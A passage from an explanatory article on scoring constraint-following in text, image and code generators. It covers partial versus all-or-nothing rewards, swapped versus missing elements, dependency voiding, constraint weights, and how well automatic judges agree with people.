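He and colleagues found the opposite for requests with many constraints. Their model reached 58.1% on AdvancedIF when trained with the all-or-nothing reward, 53.6% with the fraction, and 55.7% with an equal mix of the two. AdvancedIF also uses all-or-nothing scoring, which favours a model trained with that reward. Before training, the model already satisfied about half of the test's requests, so its groups probably contained both successes and failures. This made the reward less sparse than in the reasoning experiment. An all-or-nothing reward seems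 to work best once a model succeeds fairly often, and a fraction seems more useful before that.

Either reward still gives one number to the whole response. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) criticises such rewards as sparse and ambiguous, since a single number doesn't show which part earned it. Zou and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the whole response a reward that included partial credit, and giving the text for each smaller task an extra reward only if it met all of that task's constraints. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised scores by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with the whole-response reward alone.

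## Whether a swapped element counts the same as a missing one

A yes/no verdict gives 0 both to an invitation with the wrong date and to one with no date. The company would probably prefer the one without a date, because retailers would notice the gap and ask. In images, a swapped element is often a smaller fault than a missing one. A user who asks for three cups and gets four may still be able to use the picture, but a picture with no cups is useless.

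This variation is a good argument for a plain yes/no verdict. If a swap is sometimes worse than a drop and sometimes better, a rule that always gives swaps half credit will often be wrong. Either way, the user didn't get what they asked for, and a third label gives judges another distinction to get wrong. But developers need to know which failure occurred, since a model that omits elements may need different training from one that swaps them. Some swaps are also so close to the request that a score of 0 is misleading.

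Suppose a developer asks for code that hashes passwords with Argon2, a function that makes stolen passwords hard to recover. One model uses bcrypt, an older function with the same purpose. Another uses MD5, which is so fast that attackers can guess passwords quickly. A third stores the passwords as plain text. All three fail the constraint, but for a new website the bcrypt code would probably be fine, while the other two would be dangerous. But if the website already has accounts with Argon2 hashes, the bcrypt code would lock their owners out. The severity of the swap therefore depends on whether such accounts exist, which the request may not mention.

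Swaps in code can also be hard to see. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists invented, deprecated and incompatible library use among the common failures. A model can import the requested library but write the main operation itself, and a checker that only looks for the import line would pass that code. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) tells its coding agents that importing only constants or small helpers doesn't count as using the library.

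### A brown dog and a black cat

A swap is hardest to detect when the response contains everything the user asked for. For example, the prompt might be "a brown dog and a black cat", and the image might show a black dog and a brown cat.

A loose checklist asks whether there is a dog, a cat, something brown and something black. A checklist that binds each colour to its animal asks whether there is a dog, whether there is a cat, whether the dog is brown and whether the cat is black. These are the scores for four images, assuming that nothing else in them is brown or black:

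| Image | Loose questions | Bound questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brown dog, black cat | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Black dog, brown cat | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| Brown dog, no cat | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Grey dog, white cat | 2/4 | 2/4 |

The loose questions don't detect the exchange. The bound questions do, but they give the same score to exchanged colours, a missing cat and two unrelated colours, so only the individual answers show which error occurred.

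The same thing can happen in text. If an invitation should announce the designer at 10:00 and the director at 11:00, a program that searches for both people and both times will pass a version with the times swapped. A retailer who arrived at 11:00 to hear the designer would miss the talk.

A holistic judge sees the whole image and the whole prompt, so it may notice the swap, but it may also accept the image because all the parts are there. CLIPScore, which compares an image with its prompt as a whole, is weak at detecting swaps. Lin and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's text encoder, which tends to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words and confuses a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse.

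### Same words, different order

Winoground tests whether a scorer detects such exchanges. It has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One caption is "the moon is over the cow". The scorer rates all four combinations of image and caption. It passes an example only if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other, and each caption scores higher with its own image. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the examples, and people pass 85.5%.

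Lin and colleagues compared VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole caption, with TIFA and the Davidsonian Scene Graph, which split it. Each method used the same three vision-language models, including CLIP-FlanT5, which the team had trained itself. The table gives the percentage of examples passed:

| Vision-language model | TIFA | Davidsonian Scene Graph | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
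| InstructBLIP | 14.5 | 14.0 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 29.8 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 46.0 |

Both splitting methods did slightly worse than random scores, probably because they often gave both captions the same score, which counts as a failure.

Many of the questions couldn't have distinguished the two images. For the caption about two people and a phone, with the moods swapped, the Davidsonian Scene Graph generated questions about whether "the someone" was happy and whether there were another person and a phone, all true of both images. TIFA generated a question about who was sitting angrily, with a person, an animal, a robot and an alien as the possible answers. For the moon and the cow, the Davidsonian Scene Graph did generate a question about whether the moon was over the cow.

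Bad questions explain only part of the gap. The splitting methods also used the model's written answers, while VQAScore used the probability of "Yes". Lin and colleagues separated the two effects with CLIP-FlanT5:

| Questions | Written answer | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Split, from the Davidsonian Scene Graph | 9.8 | 28.3 |
| One question about the whole caption | 15.3 | 46.0 |

With written answers, even the single question did worse than chance. Splitting the caption still lowered the score by 17.7 points when probabilities were used instead, but much of the original gap came from how the answers were read.

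These results are from 2024, and newer models do much better. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3.5-27B. The Davidsonian Scene Graph passed 44.5% of the examples, Soft-TIFA 64.8% and VQAScore 75.5%. Soft-TIFA did better than the Davidsonian Scene Graph partly because it used probabilities and partly because its questions came from a model that saw the whole caption. VQAScore beat Soft-TIFA with ten of the eleven vision-language models in the study, though the difference was under two points with some of the weaker ones.

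Ramos and colleagues also tested the Davidsonian Scene Graph's step of turning the caption into short records before writing questions. With their own scoring method for split questions, this step lowered the pass rate from 65.8% to 44.8%. For 13% of the caption pairs, the records led to identical questions for both captions, so no vision-language model could have told the captions apart. In captions like these, the records evidently lose many of the relations they are supposed to preserve.

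When Qwen3.5-27B reasoned before answering, VQAScore rose to 78.2%. Combining the whole-caption score with the split questions, with reasoning for both, reached 80.0%. Reasoning helped with these close comparisons but didn't improve results on two other tests, where it pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and created ties.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that Winoground's usual rule understates what models can do. GPT-4.1, now an old model, passed 69.75% of examples under that rule and 91.38% under a looser one, which only requires the two correct pairings to have a higher total score than the two wrong ones. But random scores pass the looser rule half the time, and it relies on knowing that each image belongs to exactly one of the captions. Someone scoring a single generated image doesn't know that, so the usual rule is more relevant here.

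Whichever rule is used, Winoground shows only whether a scorer notices a swap. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, points out that Winoground's pass/fail format gives no insight into partial correctness. It can't show how far a score should fall when black and brown animals are in the wrong places.

### Adding errors one at a time

T2IScoreScore tests whether a score falls as an image contains more errors. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, collected about 2,800 images for 165 prompts and grouped the images for each prompt by their errors. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt who poses with some fruit, one group of images is correct, one lacks the fruit, one has a blue shirt, and one has both faults. A path through the groups starts with the correct images and moves to images with more errors.

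The test measures ordering and separation along each path. Ordering is the rank correlation between the scores and the number of errors. If a scorer gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 to images with zero, one and two errors, the last two are in the wrong order and the result is 0.5 instead of 1. Separation measures how little the scores of neighbouring groups overlap, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The table gives some of the results as percentages. "Real mistakes" are those that image generators made when given the original prompt, rather than ones the researchers planned.

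| Scorer | Ordering, all images | Ordering, real mistakes | Separation, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 |

The split questions ordered images somewhat better, but CLIPScore separated the groups better and needed about a millionth of the computation. The ordering measure also puts CLIPScore at a disadvantage, because images with the same number of errors are supposed to tie and CLIPScore's continuous scores rarely do. These results are from 2024, and stronger vision-language models would probably help the question-based methods.

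CLIPScore's good result seems to conflict with its performance on Winoground, where it passed only 7.8% of the examples. This is probably because missing fruit or a blue shirt leaves a word in the prompt without a match, which even a scorer that ignores word order can detect. When two elements trade places, every word still has a match, so a scorer can detect missing elements and simple replacements well but still miss exchanges.

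T2IScoreScore doesn't rank the missing fruit against the blue shirt, because Saxon and colleagues consider that a subjective decision. It compares images only along a path, where the later image has all the faults of the earlier one and at least one more. This is a sensible way to test scorers, since two faults are clearly worse than one of them alone, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to give a number to both the image with the missing fruit and the one with the blue shirt.

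### Half credit, near misses and penalties

Some scoring systems assign a number to the difference between a wrong element and a missing one. In *SANEval*, an object that appears in the wrong quantity earns 0.5, and a missing object earns 0. For "three suitcases and two people", an image with five suitcases and one person scores 0.5, the average of two half credits. An image with three suitcases and no people also scores 0.5. The size of the error doesn't affect the score, so thirty suitcases would earn as much as four.

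For colours, a vision-language model names each object's colour without being told which colour was requested, and a language model rates how close the two colours are. Turquoise instead of blue earns between 0.5 and 1, while grey instead of beige earns close to 0. A missing object again earns 0. Under this rule, the black dog and brown cat should score near 0, and a brown dog with no cat should score 0.5. *SANEval*'s colour score is thus lower for the exchange than for a missing animal, because it gives no separate credit for the animals being there. Its count score, by contrast, is higher for a wrong number than for a missing object.

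There is little evidence that these grades match how much people mind each fault. Four people rated 500 images, and *SANEval*'s scores had a correlation of 0.222 with the rounded averages of those ratings and 0.104 with the unrounded averages.

Other evaluators use penalties. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, tested four image generators on 48 difficult prompts. One model wrote a list for each image, with 1 to 10 points for each requirement and a penalty of 1 to 10 points for each possible error. Another model gave the verdicts and labelled each failure, for example as a missing element, a wrong count, garbled text or a colour on the wrong object. The score is:

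score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points possible) × 100

One prompt asked for four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8. Hunyuan 3.0 drew three boys and labelled the blocks "5/4", "2/5" and "8/6". For the wrong numbers, the image lost the 10 points for correct numbering and received a 4-point penalty for garbled text. With its other faults, it earned 23 of 51 points and received 16 penalty points in total, for a score of 13.7. If the blocks had been blank and no other text had been garbled, the 4-point penalty would not have applied and the score would have been 21.6, so the wrong numbers lowered this image's score more than missing numbers would have.

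The choice between half credit and a penalty matters if developers use the scores for training. When a wrong answer earns 0.5 and a blank earns 0, a model always gains by guessing. With 10 points for correct numbers and a penalty of 4 for wrong ones, guessing raises the average score only if the model has more than a 4/14 chance of being right, or about 29%. Half credit may be harmless for the number of suitcases in a picture, but it would be a bad way to score dates or doses, where a confident error can do more damage than a gap.

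The labels may be more useful than the points. Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored similarly overall (65.7 and 63.3), but Ideogram most often failed a requirement by leaving an element out (24 cases), while Hunyuan most often garbled text (20) or produced the wrong count (12). On one prompt for an engraved monument, Ideogram also replaced the requested dates with an unrelated number. Abdoli and colleagues did not check the verdicts against human judgments, and the model that wrote each list had seen the image, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

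*How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), a study of mistakes people make in videos of practical tasks, uses finer labels. It distinguishes a missing step, a step replaced by a different one, and the right step done with a wrong detail. It rates a wrong object as serious, a wrong place or tool as less serious, and a wrong manner as least serious. By analogy, a press release instead of an invitation would be a replacement, and 5 May instead of 4 May would be a wrong detail. But fixed severity ratings have limits, because a detail like the date can matter more than the rest of the invitation.

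### Saying openly what is missing

A response can also drop a constraint and say so. Suppose the company wants its showroom's phone number in the invitation but forgets to supply it. One model invents a number, another leaves it out without saying so, and a third leaves it out and adds a note that the company needs to insert it. The third response is the most useful because the company knows what to fix.

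Ordinary yes/no scoring doesn't reward admitting an omission. An omission gets a "no" whether or not the response admits it, and a judge that can't look up the number might even pass the invented one. If a program counts the sentences, the note could also break the three-sentence limit, so the most honest response could get the lowest score. Scorers such as *SANEval* examine only the picture, so a note beside it can't affect the result.

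*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* requires this kind of openness in its instructions. The coding agent must match each requirement with a function in the library or, after a search, mark it "not provided". But this is a working rule for the agent. According to the prompt, the agent will be judged on how little code it adds to the library.

If disclosure earned credit, a model could collect it by declining whatever is difficult. If each openly dropped constraint earned 0.5, a response that declined all five constraints of the invitation would score 0.5, almost as much as the 0.6 for the original. It seems safer to keep the verdict at "no" and report separately how many failures the response disclosed.

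## How to count constraints that depend on each other or matter unequally

Suppose a user asks for a picture of three red cups on a wooden table, and the image shows three red apples on a wooden table instead. A checklist might have six questions: are there cups, are there three, are they red, is there a table, is it wooden, and are they on the table? A judge that answers each question separately can answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the other five, so the image scores 5/6 even though it contains no cups.

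The score is misleading because three of the "yes" answers are about the apples. The number, colour and position were supposed to describe cups, so those three questions depend on the first one and are called its children. The question about position has a second parent, the question about the table.

When a parent fails, an evaluator can either void its children, counting them as "no" whatever the judge would answer, or drop them from the list, so they count neither for nor against the image. The table compares both methods with a flat count, which ignores dependencies.

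| Image | Flat count | Children voided | Children dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three red apples on a wooden table | 5/6 | 2/6 | 2/3 |
| One blue cup on a wooden table | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| A bare wooden table | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/3 |

The flat count ranks the apples above the blue cup, although the user wanted cups. Voiding reverses that order. Dropping gives the bare table the same score as the blue cup, so a generator's score would not improve if it attempted the cups but got their number and colour wrong.

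### Voiding as a procedure

The Davidsonian Scene Graph records which questions depend on others, called their parents. The judge first answers every question, and each answer is scored 1 or 0. A program then goes through the list and changes a question's score to 0 if any of its parents has a 0. The image's score is the average of the resulting scores. Because the program overwrites scores as it goes, a failure can also zero the children of a question's children, as long as parents come before their children in the list. If the prompt asks for a cup with a gold handle and there is no cup, the question about the handle gets a 0, and then so does the question about whether the handle is gold.

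This is necessary even when every question names the object, because a judge may still call a missing cup red. Cho and colleagues found that judges often made this kind of mistake. One answered that an image contained no car, and then that the car was playing soccer. Another found no bike but said that the stop sign was below it. Such contradictions were more common with weaker image generators, which left out more objects.

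The procedure also needs correct dependencies. Experts judged every parent-child pair valid in a sample of 30 prompts, and an automatic check of 160 prompts found 99% valid.

### Longer prompts in Arena-T2I Hard

Those prompts were mostly short. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to 310 prompts that people submitted to a public image leaderboard between January and March 2026. It deliberately uses very long prompts that produce many questions, averaging about 430 words and 31 questions each. One prompt, which has 74 questions, asks for a portrait of a young woman with two pupils in each eye, a tattoo with specific wording and a silver cross in her left ear, among many other details.

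Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions and lists each one's parents, which are the questions it depends on. A question about an object's colour or pose must depend on the question about whether the object exists, and a question about a relation must depend on the questions about both objects. Scoring starts with the questions that have no parents and works down level by level. A question gets a 0 if any of its parents failed. Otherwise the judge's answer counts, with "irrelevant" treated as "no". The score is the share of questions that end up with a "yes".

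Gemini 3 Pro Image scored highest of the 11 generators tested (0.855), just ahead of Grok Imagine (0.849), and Ideogram 3 scored lowest (0.523). The same generators, scored by the same judge, got between 0.84 and 0.95 on the Davidsonian Scene Graph's own prompts, so the new prompts are harder and separate the generators much better. Even the best one missed about 17 of the 74 details in the portrait.

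In one of three useful checks on the scoring, Ban and colleagues tested the judge by having a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash, the benchmark's judge, agreed with the person 93.0% of the time, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B agreed 91.9% of the time. A judge that always answered "yes" would have reached about 70%. The weaker Qwen3-VL-32B recognised 99% of the satisfied constraints but caught only 49% of the failures. The test used only one annotator, so it can't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

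They also compared asking the judge all the questions in one call with asking each in a separate call. The two methods gave the same verdict on 93.8% of questions on average, and the single call was cheaper and slightly more accurate. This gives some support to tests like CIFE, whose judge also sees all the constraints together.

However, a changed verdict matters more when other questions depend on it. One prompt asked for the god Vishnu under a peepal tree with green leaves and sunlight filtering through. Gemini 3 Flash answered "yes" to the tree, the leaves and the sunlight when asked about each separately. When it got all 33 questions at once, it answered "no" to the tree. The rule then voided the leaves and the sunlight too, so the image lost three points.

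The last check used GPT-5.4 to write a new set of questions and compared results on the 243 prompts for which both sets yielded scores. Every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved by more than one rank. Grok Imagine moved into first place with 0.803, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Image with 0.802.

GPT-5.4 wrote about 43 questions per prompt. The paper gives two figures for Gemini 3 Pro, about 10 in this comparison and about 31 in its description of the benchmark, so it is unclear how much finer the new lists were. A longer list doesn't by itself lower the share of questions passed, so the extra questions probably covered small details that generators often get wrong, or added more child questions under the same parents. The ranking of generators seems fairly robust, but a score of 0.855 means little without the list of questions behind it. Scores for single prompts depended more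 on the question writer, with an average correlation of 0.67 between the two sets.

### Whether voiding punishes one mistake several times

The obvious objection to voiding is that the picture of the apples loses four points for one mistake, the wrong object. The penalty also grows as the prompt describes the object in more detail. If the user had asked for three small, shiny, red ceramic cups, the picture would have lost seven points for the same mistake.

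This is not rare. Ban and colleagues also collected about 10,000 ordinary prompts from the same leaderboard to train image generators. These prompts average 18.5 questions each, and the question with the most children has 6.3 on average. If that question fails, the image loses about 40% of its points. In the most extreme prompt, 52 questions depended on a single one.

The best reply is that voiding only removes points the image didn't earn. If the user asked for red cups and the image shows red apples but no cups, the color of the apples doesn't satisfy the request. A long description of an object is also some evidence that the user cares about it.

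Cho and colleagues tested whether people see it this way. With PaLI, their strongest judge, voiding raised agreement with people from 65.2% to 73.8% of questions, and dropping the children raised it to 71.4%. The other two judges showed the same pattern. Some of the agreement comes from the instructions, which required annotators to mark questions as invalid when the object was missing, so Cho and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that people take dependencies into account without being told to.

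The result was different for whole images, which people also rated on a five-point scale for how well they matched their prompts. The correlation between these ratings and PaLI's scores was 0.571 with voiding, 0.561 with dropping and 0.570 with a flat count. Voiding was therefore hardly better than a flat count for producing a single overall score, at least for those older generators.

Evidence from training also supports voiding. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that combined the checklist with a model of people's preferences. A generator trained the same way but without voiding won 45.8% of comparisons against the one trained with it, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is modest, and a model judged the comparisons, but the result fits the argument that a flat count rewards a generator for painting something red even when the cups are missing.

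The objection is strongest when the parent fails narrowly. If Vishnu's tree is a fig of another species, its leaves are still green, and most users would count them. Splitting the parent into "Is there a tree?" and "Is it a peepal?" avoids the problem, because the leaves then depend only on the first question. Recording voided questions separately from ordinary failures also helps with repairs, because a developer who sees four failures for the apples may look for four faults when there is only one.

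### Dependent instructions in code

The same problem arises in code, especially with prohibitions, which are particularly easy to satisfy by leaving things out. Suppose a user wants a function that takes one argument and contains no loop, with a comment at the top of the file. The model writes the comment and a few lines of code, but no function. A judge could mark the function and its argument as failed but the ban on loops as satisfied, because a function that doesn't exist can't contain a loop.

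Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CodeIF*, handle this with a "rigorous" satisfaction rate. For one task with n constraints, it is:

score = (1/n) × Σ [r(j) × product of r(k) over every k that j depends on]

Here r is 1 if the code meets a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. A constraint counts only if the code also meets its prerequisites. The loose lines of code score 2/4 on a flat count and 1/4 by this formula. Unlike the procedure for images, the formula uses the original verdicts throughout. A failure therefore affects only the constraints that have the failed one as a direct prerequisite, and a constraint two steps down can still count.

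CodeIF has 1,200 tasks in four programming languages, with 12.9 constraints each on average. Language models wrote the constraint lists and the dependencies, with people reviewing the data, and GPT-4 gave the verdicts. On a sample of 150, GPT-4's correlation with experts was 0.87, and the experts' correlation with each other was 0.85. These are the scores of the five models that did best on the flat count, now all old, in percent:

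| Model | Flat count | Prerequisites required | All constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 68.9 | 38.3 |
| Gemini-Exp-1206 | 74.4 | 68.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73.6 | 67.9 | 36.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7 | 69.2 | 44.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises from fifth place to second because it loses only 3.5 points, while the others lose almost six. The last column shows that Claude fully satisfied more tasks than any other model despite meeting fewer constraints overall, so its failures must have been concentrated in fewer tasks. This may explain its smaller loss, since voiding the children of a failed parent doesn't lower the score if those children had already failed.

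Voiding a child constraint whenever its parent fails may be too harsh for some of CodeIF's dependencies. It is fair when the child makes no sense without the parent, but not when the child merely comes later. Yan and colleagues give the example of writing a function, where the programmer defines the name first, then the parameter types and then the body. This is only an order of work. A function with the wrong name is easy to rename and can still have the right parameter types.

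Another CodeIF score relies on order alone. It divides the longest unbroken run of satisfied constraints by the length of the list. A response that misses only the third of five constraints scores 2/5, while one that misses only the fifth scores 4/5. Unless the constraints are steps in a process, rearranging the list can change the score for no good reason.

### Steps and branches in text

For text, Wen, Ke and colleagues built ComplexBench (*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, 2024), which distinguishes three ways of combining constraints. "And" joins constraints that apply together, as in the invitation. A "Chain" sets tasks to complete in order, such as summarising a customer's review and then translating the summary into French. A "Selection" makes the task depend on a condition, such as thanking the customer if the review is positive and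 apologising if it is negative. These can also be nested. Of the 1,150 requests, 675 involve a chain, a selection or both.

How the constraints combine determines which ones depend on others, and the final score accounts for those dependencies. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a review, translated into French, and the model skips the summary and fluently translates the whole review. A flat list of constraints would give credit for the good French, even though the user wanted a translation of the summary. It would also give credit for politeness if the model politely thanked an angry customer when the instruction called for a different reply.

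The benchmark adds scoring questions when a request includes a selection. The simplest requests with a selection average 2.1 constraints but 2.9 scoring questions, while requests that use only "And" average 4.1 of each. The extra question presumably checks whether the model chose the right branch.

### Constraints that apply only sometimes

Standing instructions to an assistant are often conditional. Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, built a set of 75 prompts called ComplexConstraints around such cases. In one of its examples, a customer gets an automatic refund if the balance is below a threshold, unless the customer's fraud score is too high. Another prompt is a request for a restaurant schedule with extra staff on shifts when new employees are training. The company says most of the prompts contain dozens of constraints that depend on each other. The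 1,559 scoring items, it says, include requirements that a competent professional would infer without being told.

A conditional constraint whose condition is false should not earn credit. Suppose an assistant has ten conditional rules, only two of which apply to a customer's message, and it breaks both. The response scores 0.8 if the other eight count as satisfied and 0 if they are excluded. The second score is far more informative, although an evaluator may still want to check whether the assistant followed a rule that didn't apply, for example by giving a refund to someone with a high fraud score.

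Dropping a dependent constraint is therefore right in some cases, though it worked badly for the missing cups. If the request is "include a table with a caption", a response without a table fails both parts, so the caption should count as a failure. If the request is "if you include a table, give it a caption", a response without a table has done nothing wrong, and the caption should be dropped from the count. To distinguish these cases, the list of constraints has to include whether the user required the parent (here, the table) or merely allowed it, as well as which constraints depend on it.

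Where possible, whoever writes the list should determine whether each condition holds before any model answers. If the request includes the customer's balance, a person or a program can work out which rules apply, and every response is then judged against the same list. The judge has to decide only the conditions that depend on the response itself, like the one about the table.

### Giving constraints different weights

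The wrong date in the invitation is worse than an exclamation mark would have been, but neither makes the other meaningless. Dependencies can't express this difference, so an evaluator needs weights. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, attach a weight to each of almost 18,000 questions about images and compute, for each prompt:

score = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ weight

They then average these scores over prompts. If the date in the invitation had a weight of 3 and the other four constraints each had a weight of 1, the original version would score 3/7, or 0.43, instead of 0.6.

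The difficulty is deciding where the weights come from. CFBench, the Chinese-language test set, labels each constraint only as primary or secondary. In a request for an overview of a news event, for instance, the topic and the required parts are primary, while the word limit and the formatting are secondary. A response fails if it misses any primary constraint. Otherwise, its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × A, where A is the share of secondary constraints it meets, and it passes only if the score is above 0.8.

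Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a request that has one primary and three secondary constraints. A response that misses one secondary constraint scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83, and passes. A response that misses only the primary constraint fails, even though it also meets three of the four. DeepSeek-R1, the best model in the test, passed 78.3% of requests under this rule. It met every constraint in 69.9% of requests and met 90.8% of constraints on average.

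Zhang and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold based on user feedback. When GPT-4o applied the rule to a small model's responses, its verdicts agreed with experts' (kappa = 0.77). Zhang and colleagues also report that users become more tolerant of missed secondary constraints when a request has many. But they infer this from scores that already follow the rule, and the rule would produce the pattern by itself, because it allows no misses when there are one or two secondary constraints, one when there are three to five, and two when there are six or seven.

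Weights would be arbitrary if people disagreed about what matters. Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *TOWER*, had four students independently rank the importance of the questions for InFoBench requests. The average rank correlation between the students was 0.74, which is strong agreement. The team then tried three ways of having GPT-4 Turbo supply the ranking:

| Source of the ranking | Average correlation with the students |
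|---|---|
| Position in a tree of questions | 0.72 |
| Importance scores from 1 to 5 | 0.28 |
| Direct ranking | 0.13 |

The most basic question is at the top of the tree, and questions that refine it are below. For a letter from a parent to a child, "Is the text a letter?" is at the first level and "Is it warm and supportive?" at the second. Each question's weight is 1 divided by its level, so these two have weights of 1 and 1/2. The model was evidently much better at arranging questions by what they refine than at judging their importance directly.

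Ziems and colleagues also sampled several responses from the same models and selected the cases where the weighted and flat scores differed most. In 68% of these cases, people preferred the response with the higher weighted score. Weighting also changed the ranking of some models. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from fifth of seven to third, ahead of Llama 3 70B and Claude 2.1, because it did relatively well on the basic questions.

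Weighting alone doesn't solve the problem of the apples. If the cups and the table are at the first level and the other four questions are at the second, the weights add up to 4. The picture loses only the 1 for the cups and scores 0.75, slightly less than the unweighted 0.83. Also giving zero to the three questions that depend on the cups lowers the score to 0.38.

A tree also misses some differences in importance. The date and the ban on exclamation marks both refine "Is the text an invitation?", so both would probably get a weight of 1/2. CFBench's labels can rank the date higher, but the person assigning them has to know what the invitation is for. For a fixed test set, it seems worth having people add such labels to dependencies a model has drawn up. For a request a customer has just typed, the tree is a reasonable substitute for those labels.

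### Requests that can't be met in full

Sometimes two constraints contradict each other. If the company wants an invitation of at most 20 words that also includes a 30-word safety notice in full, no response can meet every constraint. The task-level rate is then 0 for every model, and the highest possible constraint-level rate is below 1.

Most test builders remove requests with contradictory constraints. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 write CodeIF's constraint lists, they let it change or delete constraints that conflicted with each other or with the task, but told it to delete as few as possible. ComplexIF's filter for solvable tasks has a similar effect. This makes a score of 100% attainable, but it leaves out a kind of request that users make. Zhang and colleagues found contradictory constraints common in logs of real requests and easy to overlook, so they made them one of CFBench's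 ten categories. Many of the leading models they compared struggled with this category.

An evaluator who keeps requests with conflicting constraints has to decide what a good response would be. Dividing by the largest number of constraints that any response could meet makes the scores comparable with others, but it treats all compromises as equal, so setting priorities is more useful. If the safety notice is primary and the word limit is secondary, a response that includes the notice and exceeds the limit at 50 words is the right compromise, and it can still pass under CFBench's rule if it meets enough of the other constraints. If both are primary, every response fails under that rule. The checklist then needs a different question, such as whether the response points out the conflict and asks the company which constraint to keep.

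## Whether splitting the judgement brings scores closer to human ones

Evaluators usually test rules for splitting, weighting and combining constraints by comparing the resulting scores with human ratings. In direct comparisons, splitting makes people agree more with each other, but it brings a judge's scores closer to theirs only under some conditions. Supporters of decomposed verification expect it to do well on this test. Chen and colleagues, for example, write that theory and evidence suggest separately checkable items consistently beat a single reward score.

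### Agreement among people

Qin and colleagues had three experts assess responses from five models to 50 InFoBench requests. The experts first gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered the yes/no questions on its checklist. They worked in this order so that the questions would not influence the overall scores.

Qin and colleagues then used both kinds of score to compare models. If one model's hotel reviews pass all eight checklist questions and another's pass seven, the first model wins. With overall scores, one expert might score the two models 5 and 4, while another gives both a 4, which counts as a tie. The table shows how much the experts agreed on wins, losses and ties, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

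| Method | Easy requests | Hard requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.532 |

This is good evidence that questions make people more consistent, but not that they make the scores more accurate. All three experts used the same list, so they didn't have to decide what mattered. If the list for the invitation left out the addressee, they could agree perfectly on a score that didn't take the addressee into account. The experts had also read the responses once before they answered the questions, which may have increased their agreement a little.

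Image ratings show a similar pattern. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people rate images that four generators made from 2,000 prompts. Half the prompts came from existing collections, and half tested specific skills such as counting. Raters used four forms: scoring an image from 1 to 5, marking individual words in the prompt, answering yes/no questions, and choosing between two images. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged over generators or pairs of generators.

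| Rating form | Existing prompts | Skill prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marking words | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Choice between two images | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The detailed forms did better on average, but not always. For images that Stable Diffusion XL made from existing prompts, alpha was 0.76 with the overall score and 0.57 with questions.

Clearer criteria can apparently make AI judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used five judges from three providers and had another model rewrite the criteria on which they disagreed most. On a set of summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. Kendall's correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

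### Judges of images

GenEval 2 provides the clearest result in favour of splitting. Kamath and colleagues score its images with Soft-TIFA, which uses templates to turn each atom of the prompt into a question. No language model writes the questions, so none can leave an atom out. The score is:

Soft-TIFA = mean of P(aᵢ | image, qᵢ) over all N atoms

Here qᵢ is the question about atom i, and P is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the right answer, aᵢ. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are satisfied. The geometric mean, which a single low probability lowers more, is meant to show whether the whole prompt is satisfied.

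Kamath and colleagues compared Soft-TIFA with VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, and with the original TIFA. All three used the same judge, Qwen3-VL. These are their AUROC values in percent, for images made from the original prompts, from versions that GPT-4o had expanded, and from both:

| Prompts used | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | VQAScore | TIFA |
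|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 91.2 |
| Expanded | 94.4 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| Both | 94.5 | 93.0 | 92.4 | 91.6 |

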